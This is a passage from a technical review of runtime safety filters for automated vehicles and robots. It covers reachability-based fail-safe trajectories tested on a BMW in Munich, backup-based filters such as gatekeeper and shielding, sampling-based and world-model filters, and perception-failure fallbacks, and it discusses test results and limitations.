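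Much of the other work tries to relax the fixed parameters. *SafeCast* (2025) estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of road users and uses them to forecast traffic. This makes the forecasts less cautious, but drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so the recordings don't reliably show the worst case that the proof must cover. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, to adjust the safety limits to the conditions around the car. That could shorten the gap on a dry road and lengthen it on ice, as Koopman and colleagues wanted. But the safe distance then depends on a learned model, and if that model mistakes black ice for wet asphalt, the car will follow too closely to stop in time.

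## Fail-safe trajectories tested on a BMW in Munich

Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) works with areas of road, rather than the distances between pairs of road users that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses. Its software computes every place that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds and plans an emergency manoeuvre through the space that remains. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives with an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) describes a later version, tested on a BMW 7 Series. Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), covers the experiments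 in more detail. Pek worked at BMW at the time, and the company supported the tests.

### One planning cycle

The software repeats this cycle several times a second:

1. A motion planner proposes an *intended trajectory*, which gives the car's path and its speed at every moment. It is comfortable, and free of collisions if other road users do what they will most likely do.
2. The software predicts everywhere that each of them could legally be.
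3. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car can still escape. The time until then is the *time-to-react*.
4. From that moment on, it plans a *fail-safe trajectory* that avoids all the predicted areas and ends in a state where the car can stay safe, such as a standstill in a permitted place.
5. It joins the first part of the intended trajectory to the fail-safe trajectory. The car may only drive combined trajectories of this kind.

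If the software cannot complete the cycle, the car continues on the combined trajectory from the previous one, so the inductive argument for safety filters applies. The car does not have to carry out the whole emergency manoeuvre. As soon as the software verifies a new intended trajectory, normal driving resumes.

Reachable sets grow so quickly that after a few seconds they often block part of the intended trajectory. Software that required the whole trajectory to be clear would reject many sensible plans. Pek and Althoff solve this by joining the two trajectories, so that only the first part of the intended one must be clear, provided that an emergency manoeuvre can follow it.

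### Every legal movement of every road user

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) explains how the software predicts where other road users could go. The predictions are based on assumptions from physics and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. By default, the software assumes that a car never accelerates or brakes at more than 8 m/s², exceeds the speed limit by more than 20%, reverses or drives in a lane for oncoming traffic. It also assumes that a car merging in front of the self-driving car leaves a safe distance.

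Computing exactly what a real car can do within these limits would take too long, so the software uses several simpler models. Each model allows every movement a real car can make and some impossible ones. The real car must be in the overlap of their predictions, so the software keeps only that.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s on a street with a limit of 50 km/h. The simplest model lets it accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction, including sideways. After $t$ seconds, its centre is within a circle of radius $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 8t^2$ around the point it would have reached at constant speed. After 2 seconds, the radius is 16 metres and the circle is centred 20 metres ahead, so the car could be anywhere from 4 to 36 metres ahead, or well off the road. Another model keeps the car in its lanes and limits its engine power and speed, which reduces the farthest distance to about 28 metres. Ruling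 out reversing raises the nearest distance from 4 metres to 6.25, where the car would stop if it braked as hard as possible.

If a road user breaks an assumption, the software loosens or drops that assumption for that road user. For example, once a car starts to reverse, the prediction allows it to move backwards.

### Road users that the sensors cannot see

Sensors cannot measure the position, heading or speed of a hidden road user, so Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, replace each missing measurement with an interval. Wherever a relevant lane crosses the edge of the sensors' visible area, they assume a car that could be anywhere along that edge, with any heading and speed within set ranges. Their software then draws a polygon around everywhere this car could reach. Simulating many hidden cars with random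 speeds would not give a guarantee, because they might not include a dangerous speed.

Suppose a side road disappears behind a container, the speed limit is 50 km/h and the software allows for 10% speeding. After 2 seconds, a hidden car could be anywhere from the edge of the sensors' view, if it was standing there, to 31 metres past it, if it was driving at 55 km/h. The software treats that whole stretch of lane as occupied. As the self-driving car creeps forward, its sensors see further up the side road and the edge moves back, until the occupied stretch no longer reaches the junction.

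Orzechowski and colleagues tested this in simulation. Koschi and Althoff extended it to cyclists, stationary obstacles and pedestrians, who may walk in any direction. Their software saves time by leaving out hidden road users that cannot affect the car's route, and hidden cars whose possible positions another hidden car already covers. At a simulated junction with a sensor range of 33 metres, it had to account for 3 hidden cars, 2 cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. People can also step out of a doorway in full view of the sensors, so engineers have to add such places to the map.

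On public roads, Koschi and Althoff used a fixed rectangle as the visible area and ignored anything hidden inside it. Those drives therefore tested the method at the limit of the sensors' range, but not where objects such as parked vans block the view.

### The last moment to react

To find the time-to-react, the software looks for the last state on the intended trajectory from which the car can stay safe indefinitely (an *invariably safe* state), either by braking behind the vehicle ahead or by swerving into the next lane. The braking distance follows much the same formula as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Swerving takes a time of

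$$t_{eva} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}} + \delta,$$

where $d$ is the sideways distance to the next lane, $a$ is the greatest sideways acceleration and $\delta$ is the delay of the steering.

In the BMW tests, $d$ was 3.5 metres, $a$ was 8 m/s² and $\delta$ was 0.3 seconds, so swerving takes 1.24 seconds at any speed. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) must therefore start to swerve at least 17 metres away. Braking at the tests' limit of 4 m/s², with the same delay, takes 28 metres. Below about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), braking takes less distance than swerving.

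If the intended trajectory goes straight towards an obstacle 50 metres away at 13.9 m/s, the time-to-react is 1.6 seconds when the car can only brake and 2.4 seconds when the next lane is free. Waiting until the last moment gives the danger time to pass, but makes the ride rougher if the danger remains. Pek acknowledges that the most comfortable emergency manoeuvre would start earlier.

### Why the emergency planner is fast

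Planning speed and steering together is a hard optimisation problem. A car's sideways speed is roughly its overall speed multiplied by the angle between its heading and the road. When both are unknown, their product makes the equations nonlinear. A solver may then return a manoeuvre that is better than all similar ones but far from the best, or take too long to find any.

Pek and Althoff avoid this by planning the motion along the road first. The unknown is the position $s(t)$, and the planner controls its fourth derivative so that the acceleration changes smoothly:

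$$\frac{d^4 s}{dt^4} = u(t), \qquad s_{min}(t) \le s(t) \le s_{max}(t).$$

The limits come from the predicted areas behind and ahead. This step fixes the speed $v(t)$ for every moment. The planner then finds the sideways position $d(t)$, the heading $\theta(t)$ and the curvature $\kappa(t)$ of the car's path from

$$\dot{d} = v(t)\,(\theta - \theta_{road}), \qquad \dot{\theta} = v(t)\,\kappa.$$

Because $v(t)$ is now a known number at each moment, these equations are linear. Both steps minimise a quadratic cost, which penalises harsh movements, under linear constraints, so each problem is *convex*. Its cost surface is bowl-shaped, which means a solver that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point and cannot get stuck in a higher dip.

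The required braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The planner approximates this curve with a series of straight lines that never fall below it, so the constraints stay linear and the car keeps slightly more room than necessary.

The two steps still have to share the tyres' grip. Before planning the motion along the road, the software works out how much sideways acceleration a swerve will need. If the car would reach the obstacle in 1.3 seconds, the steering delay leaves 1 second to move 3.5 metres sideways, which takes 7 m/s². If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, that leaves $\sqrt{8^2 - 7^2}$, or 3.9 m/s², for braking.

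Because the planner handles the two motions separately, it may miss manoeuvres that combine hard braking and steering in a complicated way. Pek and Althoff accept this because the planner tries only simple manoeuvres and can still use the previous fail-safe trajectory if it finds no new one. The planner first checks whether braking alone is enough, since passengers usually prefer braking to swerving.

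### 127 drives on a closed track

Pek carried out the 127 drives on 13 and 14 August 2018 at a fenced BMW site near Maisach, in weather ranging from heavy rain to sunshine. The car drove at up to 15 m/s, and nobody else was allowed on the track. A foam car and a foam pedestrian served as obstacles, which the BMW detected with its own sensors. Moving cars and the pedestrian's movements were simulated in software.

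Some drives used a deliberately erratic planner that chose random speeds and wove from side to side. In one drive, the planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s towards the foam car without reacting to it. Seven seconds into the drive, the fail-safe trajectory took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of it. In another, the BMW was going faster, and the software swerved into the next lane because it could start swerving later than it could start braking.

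In the cut-in test, a simulated car about 45 metres ahead moved into the BMW's lane and braked hard. The BMW, driving at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder. In a similar test with a starting gap of 54 metres, the researchers did not let the software use the shoulder, and the BMW made an emergency stop instead.

In the pedestrian test, the software simulated the dummy stepping into the lane at 1.5 m/s. The BMW swerved into the left lane at 12.2 m/s and then stopped. Its sideways acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the drives. The researchers timed the step to coincide with the time-to-react, to force a swerve. They also assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s² and walk no faster than 2 m/s. The test shows that the car can swerve hard, but it is weak evidence of how the car would respond to a child who runs into the road.

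The BMW avoided a collision in every drive. The software needed 13 milliseconds to verify the stop in front of the foam car, 26 for the cut-in and 23 for the pedestrian, on a processor the researchers had slowed to 1.2 GHz.

However, the car was at one point 2.25 metres from its planned position, slightly more than its own width. With an error of that size, a car can hit something even if its planned trajectory is collision-free. Pek and Althoff mention enlarging the obstacles in the software by a safety margin, but they leave the problem outside their study. Pek also tried building fail-safe trajectories from a library of 16,000 one-second movements with known error bounds. In one swerve, the area the car might occupy extended beyond the edge of the road. A planner that fully allowed for such errors would therefore have to reject some manoeuvres that worked on the track.

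In November 2018, Koschi and Althoff tested a simpler version in a car park with a moving pedestrian. A self-driving BMW 5 Series followed a set path at 2 m/s, using a planner that ignored pedestrians. The car stopped when the pedestrian blocked its way, and the software verified a new trajectory after the pedestrian had walked off.

### A human drive through Munich traffic

On the afternoon of 13 March 2019, the researchers recorded four drives in city traffic, with a human at the wheel, along a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim. The prediction software ran live in the car, but the researchers planned the fail-safe trajectories afterwards because the authorities had not yet approved automatic driving there. The researchers treated the driver as the nominal controller and assumed at each check that the driver's current input would stay the same for 6 seconds.

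Pek and Althoff analysed the drive with the most interventions. Over 21 minutes, the software made 6,157 checks and found a new fail-safe trajectory in 6,056 of them, or 98.36%. In the other 101, a self-driving car would have had to follow its previous fail-safe trajectory. The researchers examined each intervention by hand and judged 47 justified and 54 unnecessary.

| Cause of the intervention | Judgement | Checks |
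|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | Justified | 26 |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | Justified | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | Justified | 3 |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | Unnecessary | 33 |
| Solver failed in a safe situation | Unnecessary | 14 |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | Unnecessary | 7 |

The model had no right-of-way rules, so the software predicted that oncoming drivers would turn across the car's path even when they had to give way. Adding those rules should remove many of the unnecessary interventions, but the car would then depend on other drivers giving way.

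On average, the prediction took 20.1 milliseconds and the planning took 16.1. That is fast enough for more than 20 checks a second, though the car updated its picture of its surroundings only about five times a second.

Intervening in 1.64% of checks seems rare, and at the test's checking rate the 101 failures add up to only about 21 seconds. Many of them belonged to the same event. For example, all seven map failures came from one vehicle that turned into a car park. Passengers would care more about the number of separate interventions, which Pek and Althoff do not give. The longest unnecessary intervention would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice, but this seems optimistic for a car that loses a third of its speed so quickly. A driver close behind would also have to react.

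Pek also reports that the software never wrongly judged a situation to be safe. This follows from his definition, which counts a situation as safe if it meets the legal specification the software checks. Counting actual near misses would have been a stronger test.

Pek tested how the interventions feel by putting 31 people in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. They tried five dangerous motorway scenarios with and without the fail-safe software, and rated driving with it significantly higher for safety in four scenarios and for comfort in three. But the ordinary cruise control ignored vehicles that cut in, while the version with the software received information about them. The better ratings may therefore be partly due to this extra information rather than the fail-safe trajectories.

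### Simulations of dangerous city scenes

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues applied the method to dangerous situations recorded in real traffic (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020). The car followed only trajectories the software had verified, even when its planner ignored everyone else on the road.

Pek's thesis describes three recorded scenes of this kind. In the first, the car had to turn left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic. The software made it wait until a cyclist had passed and then let it turn ahead of the oncoming vehicles. Any fail-safe trajectory had to stop the car before or after the junction. In the second scene, the car changed lanes in dense traffic. At first its fallback was to swerve back into its old lane if a vehicle approaching from behind sped up, but it never needed to use this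 fallback.

In the third scene, a man looking at his phone walked into the road. The law forbade him to cross there, so the researchers had already removed that rule from the prediction. The software slowed the car in time. Pek leaves the decision about when to remove such rules to a separate prediction module, so the test does not show that the car would have anticipated the man's behaviour on its own.

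With the planner that ignored other road users, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² at the junction and stopped there for less than 2 seconds. In the pedestrian scene, it averaged 6.4 m/s, compared with 6.1 m/s with an ordinary planner. The fallback can compensate for a very poor planner, but the ride is rougher.

TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) quotes Althoff as saying that the software does not reduce driving performance. Several independent experts disagreed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expected slow, stop-and-go driving. John McDermid of the University of York noted that in one example the car was on a fail-safe trajectory more than half the time, which could make it a nuisance and possibly a danger to others. The researchers had chosen especially difficult scenes, so his example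 does not contradict the 1.64% from the ordinary drive. But neither figure comes from a car that drove itself in traffic, where its braking would have changed what other drivers did next.

### What legal safety leaves out

Pek and colleagues call their guarantee *legal safety*, which means that a self-driving car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff criticise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee depends on a similar, more formally stated assumption.

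Koschi and Althoff measured how often the road users on the four drives broke the assumptions in the prediction.

| Assumption | Share of predictions in which the software had to relax it |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles drive at no more than 120% of the speed limit | 0.21% |
| Pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
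| Pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Cyclists stay on the parts of the road mapped for them | 31.07% |

Most of these cases came from uncertain measurements or gaps in the map, but some road users did break the assumptions. The limits for pedestrians look especially low, since anyone who jogs exceeds 2 m/s. The software relaxes an assumption only after observing a violation, and by then the stored fail-safe trajectory may no longer be safe. Pek leaves manoeuvres that would reduce the harm of an unavoidable crash to future work.

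Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex told the Science Media Centre that it would be little comfort to a victim's family to hear that the car had not, strictly speaking, caused a collision it could have avoided. He also objected that the car is allowed to follow only legal trajectories, even when a harmless breach of the rules would prevent a serious crash. In the Munich drive, the human driver got past the pedestrian by moving slightly into the oncoming lane when the software could not find a new way to stop.

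When the planner brakes in the car's own lane, it ignores the vehicles behind, because the law requires them to keep their distance. Zheng and colleagues warn that a fail-safe manoeuvre may cause a collision if others do not follow the rules.

Like other fallbacks, this one fails if the sensors miss an obstacle, and McDermid pointed out that wrong data can cause errors in both the planner and the checker if they share sensors. The software must also classify each road user correctly. With Koschi and Althoff's default values, a standing pedestrian can move at most 4 metres in 3 seconds, while a cyclist can cover almost 16. If the software classifies a waiting cyclist as a pedestrian, the area it predicts for the cyclist is much too small.

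Measurement errors can also make the guarantee less reliable. Pek's software represents the uncertainty in a position or speed as an interval derived from the standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed and the interval extends one standard deviation in each direction, the true value lies outside it about a third of the time. A wider interval would make the guarantee more reliable but cause more interventions.

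Finally, the proof covers the mathematics but not the computer program, where a memory error could produce a wrong result. Pek proposes redundant hardware and a machine-checked proof that the code matches the mathematics. Such a proof is more realistic for this code than for the whole driving system because the code has only a few thousand lines. The strictest safety level for car components, ASIL D, allows fewer than one failure in 100 million hours.

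### Newer versions and the step to production cars

Researchers have since combined fail-safe trajectories with newer kinds of planner. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, reachability analysis checks them, and the software computes fail-safe trajectories in parallel.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) deals with hidden road users. The car may follow a "hopeful" plan only if the software also finds a fallback that works against everything that could be hidden, within limits set by traffic rules.

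*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) aims to reduce unnecessary caution by learning reachable sets during the drive. Smaller sets give the car more room, but a set learned from calm driving could leave out a sudden swerve.

The BMW tests showed that the method runs on a real car, but the full version controlled the car only on a closed track. In 2020, Pek named automatic driving in city traffic as the next step. For production cars, Pek and Althoff want the authorities to define legal safety first, so that manufacturers have a standard for certifying the software.

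## Backup filters around learned controllers

The Munich software computes a new emergency manoeuvre for every situation, which requires a specialised planner. Engineers can instead write one fallback controller in advance, for example one that brakes and keeps to the lane, and have a filter simulate it from the state the car is about to enter. If the simulation ends safely, the nominal controller may stay in control. As with other safety filters, the nominal controller can be a neural network.

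Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compared three backup filters: Backup Control Barrier Functions (Backup CBF), Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper. The comparison favors gatekeeper, which their own laboratory at the University of Michigan developed. This connection doesn't affect their proofs, but it is a reason to look closely at the simulations they chose.

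### The validity check

All three filters need a fallback controller and a control-invariant set in which it can keep the car. Shielding and gatekeeper simulate a *candidate trajectory*, in which the nominal controller drives for a time $T_S$ and the fallback then drives for a time $T_B$. The candidate is *valid* if it meets two conditions:

- The car stays in the safe set throughout $T_S + T_B$.
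- At the end, the car is in the control-invariant set.

This check covers a single trajectory, so it doesn't require computing the whole recoverable set beforehand, as Phan and colleagues did with the ellipsoid for their pendulum. This makes it better suited to cars, whose equations of motion are nonlinear and have too many variables for that computation. Like the earlier checks, this one relies on an accurate model of the car.

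### Backup CBF: the smallest sufficient change

Backup CBF simulates the fallback from the car's present state and records the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way. The car is recoverable as long as $h$ is not negative. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that the engineers choose. (Kim and colleagues allow other increasing functions of $h$ on the right.) Among all commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the nominal command. The fallback itself never drives the car and serves only to define the limit.

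For a car at speed $v$ and distance $D$ from a stationary obstacle, with a fallback that brakes at $b$ and no reaction delay, the margin is the gap that would remain after stopping:

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the car accelerates at $a$, this margin changes at the rate $-v(1 + a/b)$, so the condition becomes

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

When $v = 15$ m/s, $b = 5$ m/s² and $\gamma = 1$ per second, a car with a margin of 20 metres may still accelerate at up to 1.7 m/s². With 15 metres it may at most hold its speed, with 7.5 metres it must brake at at least 2.5 m/s², and with no margin it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

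The filter therefore intervenes gradually, which passengers should prefer to a sudden stop. It also intervenes early. With a margin of 15 metres, the car could hold its speed for another second before it had to brake fully, but the filter already blocks any acceleration. A larger $\gamma$ makes the intervention later and harsher. In practice, the filter applies a similar condition at a limited number of points along the simulated fallback, rather than to the smallest margin.

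### Shielding and gatekeeper: when to switch

Model Predictive Shielding tests one candidate, in which the nominal controller drives for a single time step $\Delta t$ before the fallback takes over. If this candidate is valid, the nominal command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the fallback drives.

gatekeeper uses the same check but tries many switching times, up to a search horizon $T_H$, and keeps the latest one that works:

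$$T_S^* = \max\{T_S \in \{0, \Delta t, 2\Delta t, \dots, T_H\} : \text{the candidate is valid}\}.$$

The nominal controller drives if the time $T_S^*$ is greater than zero, and it can keep driving until that time runs out without a new search at every step. The Munich software's time-to-react is a similar quantity. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025), a machine whose search finds nothing continues with its last valid plan, as in the inductive argument.

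Shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. If a state passes the shielding test, the candidate with switching time $\Delta t$ is valid. Because gatekeeper's search includes $\Delta t$, it finds a switching time at least that long and also accepts the nominal command. Shielding can reject a command that gatekeeper accepts, because a later switch may work where an immediate one fails.

The relation between gatekeeper and Backup CBF is looser. If Backup CBF leaves the nominal command unchanged in a state and in all nearby recoverable states, the nominal controller can drive for at least a short time without losing the fallback, so gatekeeper also accepts the state. Kim and colleagues could not extend this result to states on the edge of the region where Backup CBF is inactive, because the filter might intervene an instant later.

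Shielding and gatekeeper can handle the same motorway bridge differently. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s, its only fallback is to pull onto the hard shoulder and stop within 60 metres, and the road ahead crosses a 100-metre bridge without a shoulder. When the car is 61 metres from the bridge, one more step of 0.1 seconds would bring it to 59 metres, too close to stop on the shoulder. Shielding therefore rejects the step and the car pulls over, as it would before every such bridge. If the car kept going, the fallback would work again after about 8 seconds, on the far side. With a search horizon of 10 seconds, gatekeeper detects this and lets the car cross, but with a horizon of 6 seconds it stops the car as shielding does.

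While crossing, however, the car has no working fallback, only a prediction that it won't need one. The guarantee still holds if the check covers everything other road users could do during those 8 seconds. But reachable sets grow quickly, so a long stretch through traffic would often fail the check.

Gatekeeper can also be harder to use with a learned controller than shielding is, because it must predict how the controller will drive for several seconds. Shielding needs only the next command, which the controller has already issued. The prediction is easy if the controller outputs a planned trajectory, but if it reacts directly to camera images, the filter would have to predict the images too.

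### Three simulations

Kim and colleagues first simulated a point that moves on a plane, can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² in each direction and has to avoid a disc in the middle. The nominal controller steered it to a line on one side of the disc, and the fallback steered it to a line on the other side. The researchers tested many starting positions at a speed of 2 m/s. Backup CBF and shielding rejected many states from which the nominal controller would have passed the disc safely, because an early switch to the fallback would not have worked. gatekeeper accepted many of these states by planning to switch later.

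In the second simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a pocket in the wall. With either backup CBF or shielding, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass and then reached the goal.

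The third simulation used a detailed model of a car on a five-lane road. Another vehicle was moving in the next lane, and the fallback was to change to an empty lane beyond it. Although the car's own lane was clear, backup CBF and shielding made the car change lanes, while gatekeeper let it drive straight on.

| Filter | Corridor: share of time under unchanged nominal control | Corridor: goal reached | Road: share of time under unchanged nominal control | Computing time per step (corridor / road) |
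|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 / 27.9 ms |
| Shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 / 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, one candidate at a time | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 / 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, candidates in parallel | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 1.3 / 3.0 ms |

These figures are averages over only five runs per scenario, and they are somewhat unfair to Backup CBF because they count a slight steering correction the same as a complete takeover. The road scenario also depends on an awkward fallback. If the fallback had been to brake in the clear lane, shielding would probably have accepted every step. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a poor fallback makes all three filters more cautious.

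Still, the lane change exposes a weakness in all three filters. They check whether the fallback would work after a command, not whether continuing to drive would be safe. Kim and colleagues call this "safety evaluation on backup". A filter can therefore carry out an unnecessary manoeuvre just because that manoeuvre will soon be impossible. gatekeeper reduces the problem by looking further ahead, but it still rejects a safe drive if no fallback becomes available within its search horizon.

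Vielmetti and colleagues avoided part of this problem with a fallback that keeps moving. In their simulated city, aircraft flew in formation behind a leader whose path the software had verified in advance, and each follower's fallback was to join that path. None collided in 100 random trials. The proof depends on the aircraft sharing their plans, as in the F-16 simulations of Mehmood and colleagues. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) used the same pattern to let a simulated quadrotor try manoeuvres that reveal its dynamics, provided that a safe fallback remains.

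### Searching for a fallback by sampling

A filter will also intervene less often if it has more than one fallback to choose from. The filter that Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) present in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* generates hundreds of them at every step:

1. It predicts the state that the nominal command would lead to.
2. From there it simulates $N$ randomly drawn sequences of commands, each of which ends in a control-invariant set, for example at a standstill.
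3. If at least one sequence avoids a collision, the nominal command goes through and the filter stores the safest sequence.
4. If none does, the filter carries out the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

Safety follows from the usual induction. The new element is a guarantee about excessive caution. If the filter intervenes, then with a confidence of at least $1-\beta$, no more than a share $\epsilon$ of the sequences it could have drawn were safe, provided that

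$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right).$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, this gives 757 samples, more than twice as many as a direct calculation requires. If a tenth of the possible sequences were safe, the chance that 350 independent samples would all miss them would be $0.9^{350}$, which is below $10^{-16}$.

The guarantee depends on which manoeuvres the filter samples. If nearly all its samples are swerves to the left, it may intervene even when there is plenty of room on the right. Park and colleagues therefore used a method that pushes the samples apart. In a test among obstacles, their robot reached its goal, while a filter whose samples clustered around one manoeuvre left the robot stuck. On a grid of positions with the same speed and heading, their filter intervened at 4,672 positions and the clustering one at 5,730. Using ten times as many samples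 reduced their filter's count only to 4,549, so spreading the samples out helped far more than adding more.

Park and colleagues also put the filter around a neural network that coordinated vehicles at a simulated junction without traffic lights. Without the filter, the network caused collisions in 4 of 100 runs with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. There were no collisions with the filter, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 runs respectively, so with five vehicles it intervened in at least 23 runs that would have had no collision. All the vehicles followed fixed paths and the filter could adjust each one's acceleration, which makes the task much easier than driving among vehicles it can't control.

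### What a learned world model leaves out

The simulations above start from a known state and known equations. A robot that works from camera images may have neither. Developers increasingly give such robots a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent*, and predicts how the latent will change after an action. A safety filter can then use the latent to check whether an action is safe. But two scenes that look different in camera images may have almost the same latent. The filter then has to treat an action the same way in both scenes, even if it is safe in one and dangerous in the other.

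In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse in order to block the unsafe ones. They sort recorded actions into cells, so that each cell holds similar actions in situations with similar latents. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a filter gives one answer per cell, it must refuse every cell with an unsafe action in it to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe action, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse.

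Mootz and colleagues tested their filter on a ball in a simulated maze with a block at a random place. The filter received camera images and the ball's position and velocity, and its fallback was to brake. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking after it. They trained a classifier to score each action's danger, then scored 598 unsafe actions left out of its training and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, so only ten of them would have passed. This procedure, *conformal calibration*, limits the chance of accepting a new unsafe action to 2%, as long as the new action comes from the same kind of data.

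The study compared three sources for the filter's latent: the world model itself, a world model also trained on safety labels, and a separate network trained only on safety labels.

| Source of the latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions due to the block accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
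| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The plain world model had learned to ignore the block, even though the camera showed it. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the plain world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. Luo and colleagues had found a similar defect in their cooling networks, whose predictions often ignored the proposed action. The filter on the plain world model still accepted only about 2% of all unsafe actions, so the headline figure again hid the problem.

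Without any filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The filter with the separate safety network cut these to 6% and 1% without reducing the share of goals reached. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts because they stopped the ball so often.

The exact overlap depends on how finely the researchers divide the latent, and all these results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% limit applies to the random actions in the recorded data, but a planner may propose quite different ones. Even where the limit applies, it is a much weaker guarantee than the one from the inductive argument, since a car that meets thousands of hazards would get some of them wrong.

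### Checking the trip as well as the next few seconds

A filter that only prevents collisions won't stop a car from driving safely to the wrong place. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) added checks on whether the car can still pass its required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and arrive within its fuel budget. They tested these checks in a driving simulator by inserting faults into the route commands, such as one that skips a checkpoint.

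The faulty planner completed 44% of 108 runs. A Simplex system that monitored only driving safety did no better and detected none of the route faults. With the new checks, the car completed 73% of runs and entered a restricted area in 15%, down from 31%. The checks also raised a neural network's success rate from 28% to 75% in a smaller test of 36 runs. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% to 11% of workable commands, depending on how far ahead it checked.

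Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts what would happen if the car continued with the nominal command, but it does not check that the fallback would work if it rejected that command. This is the opposite of the weakness Kim and colleagues describe. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had already taken over but could not save the trip, and in 24 of them driving safety failed as well. They attribute the failures mainly to the fallback's limited abilities and propose stronger recovery control and replanning. Checking the fallback before each command, as shielding does, would address the problem earlier, while the car still has a way out.

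### When perception fails

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone studied what happens when learned perception fails during a trip. They simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway while a neural network, trained on clear mornings, estimated its position from camera images. In each of the 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately became much worse, and the aircraft left the runway.

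The remedy begins with a *recovery region*, a control-invariant set in which the machine can stay without the learned perception. For example, a delivery drone that has landed in a field doesn't need an obstacle detector to avoid midair collisions. But it must be able to reach the field, and a blind descent could end in a tree or on a road. The software therefore has to keep a landing place within reach while the cameras still work.

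It does this with *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. At each step, Fallback-Safe MPC computes a nominal plan and a fallback plan under three conditions:

- The fallback plan must reach the recovery region within a fixed number of steps, whatever the disturbances and ordinary perception errors within set bounds.
- It may use only measurements that stay reliable when the network fails, such as those from a motion sensor.
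- Both plans must begin with the same command.

Because the plans share their first command, the machine can carry it out before choosing between them. If a monitor reports a perception failure at the next step, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid.

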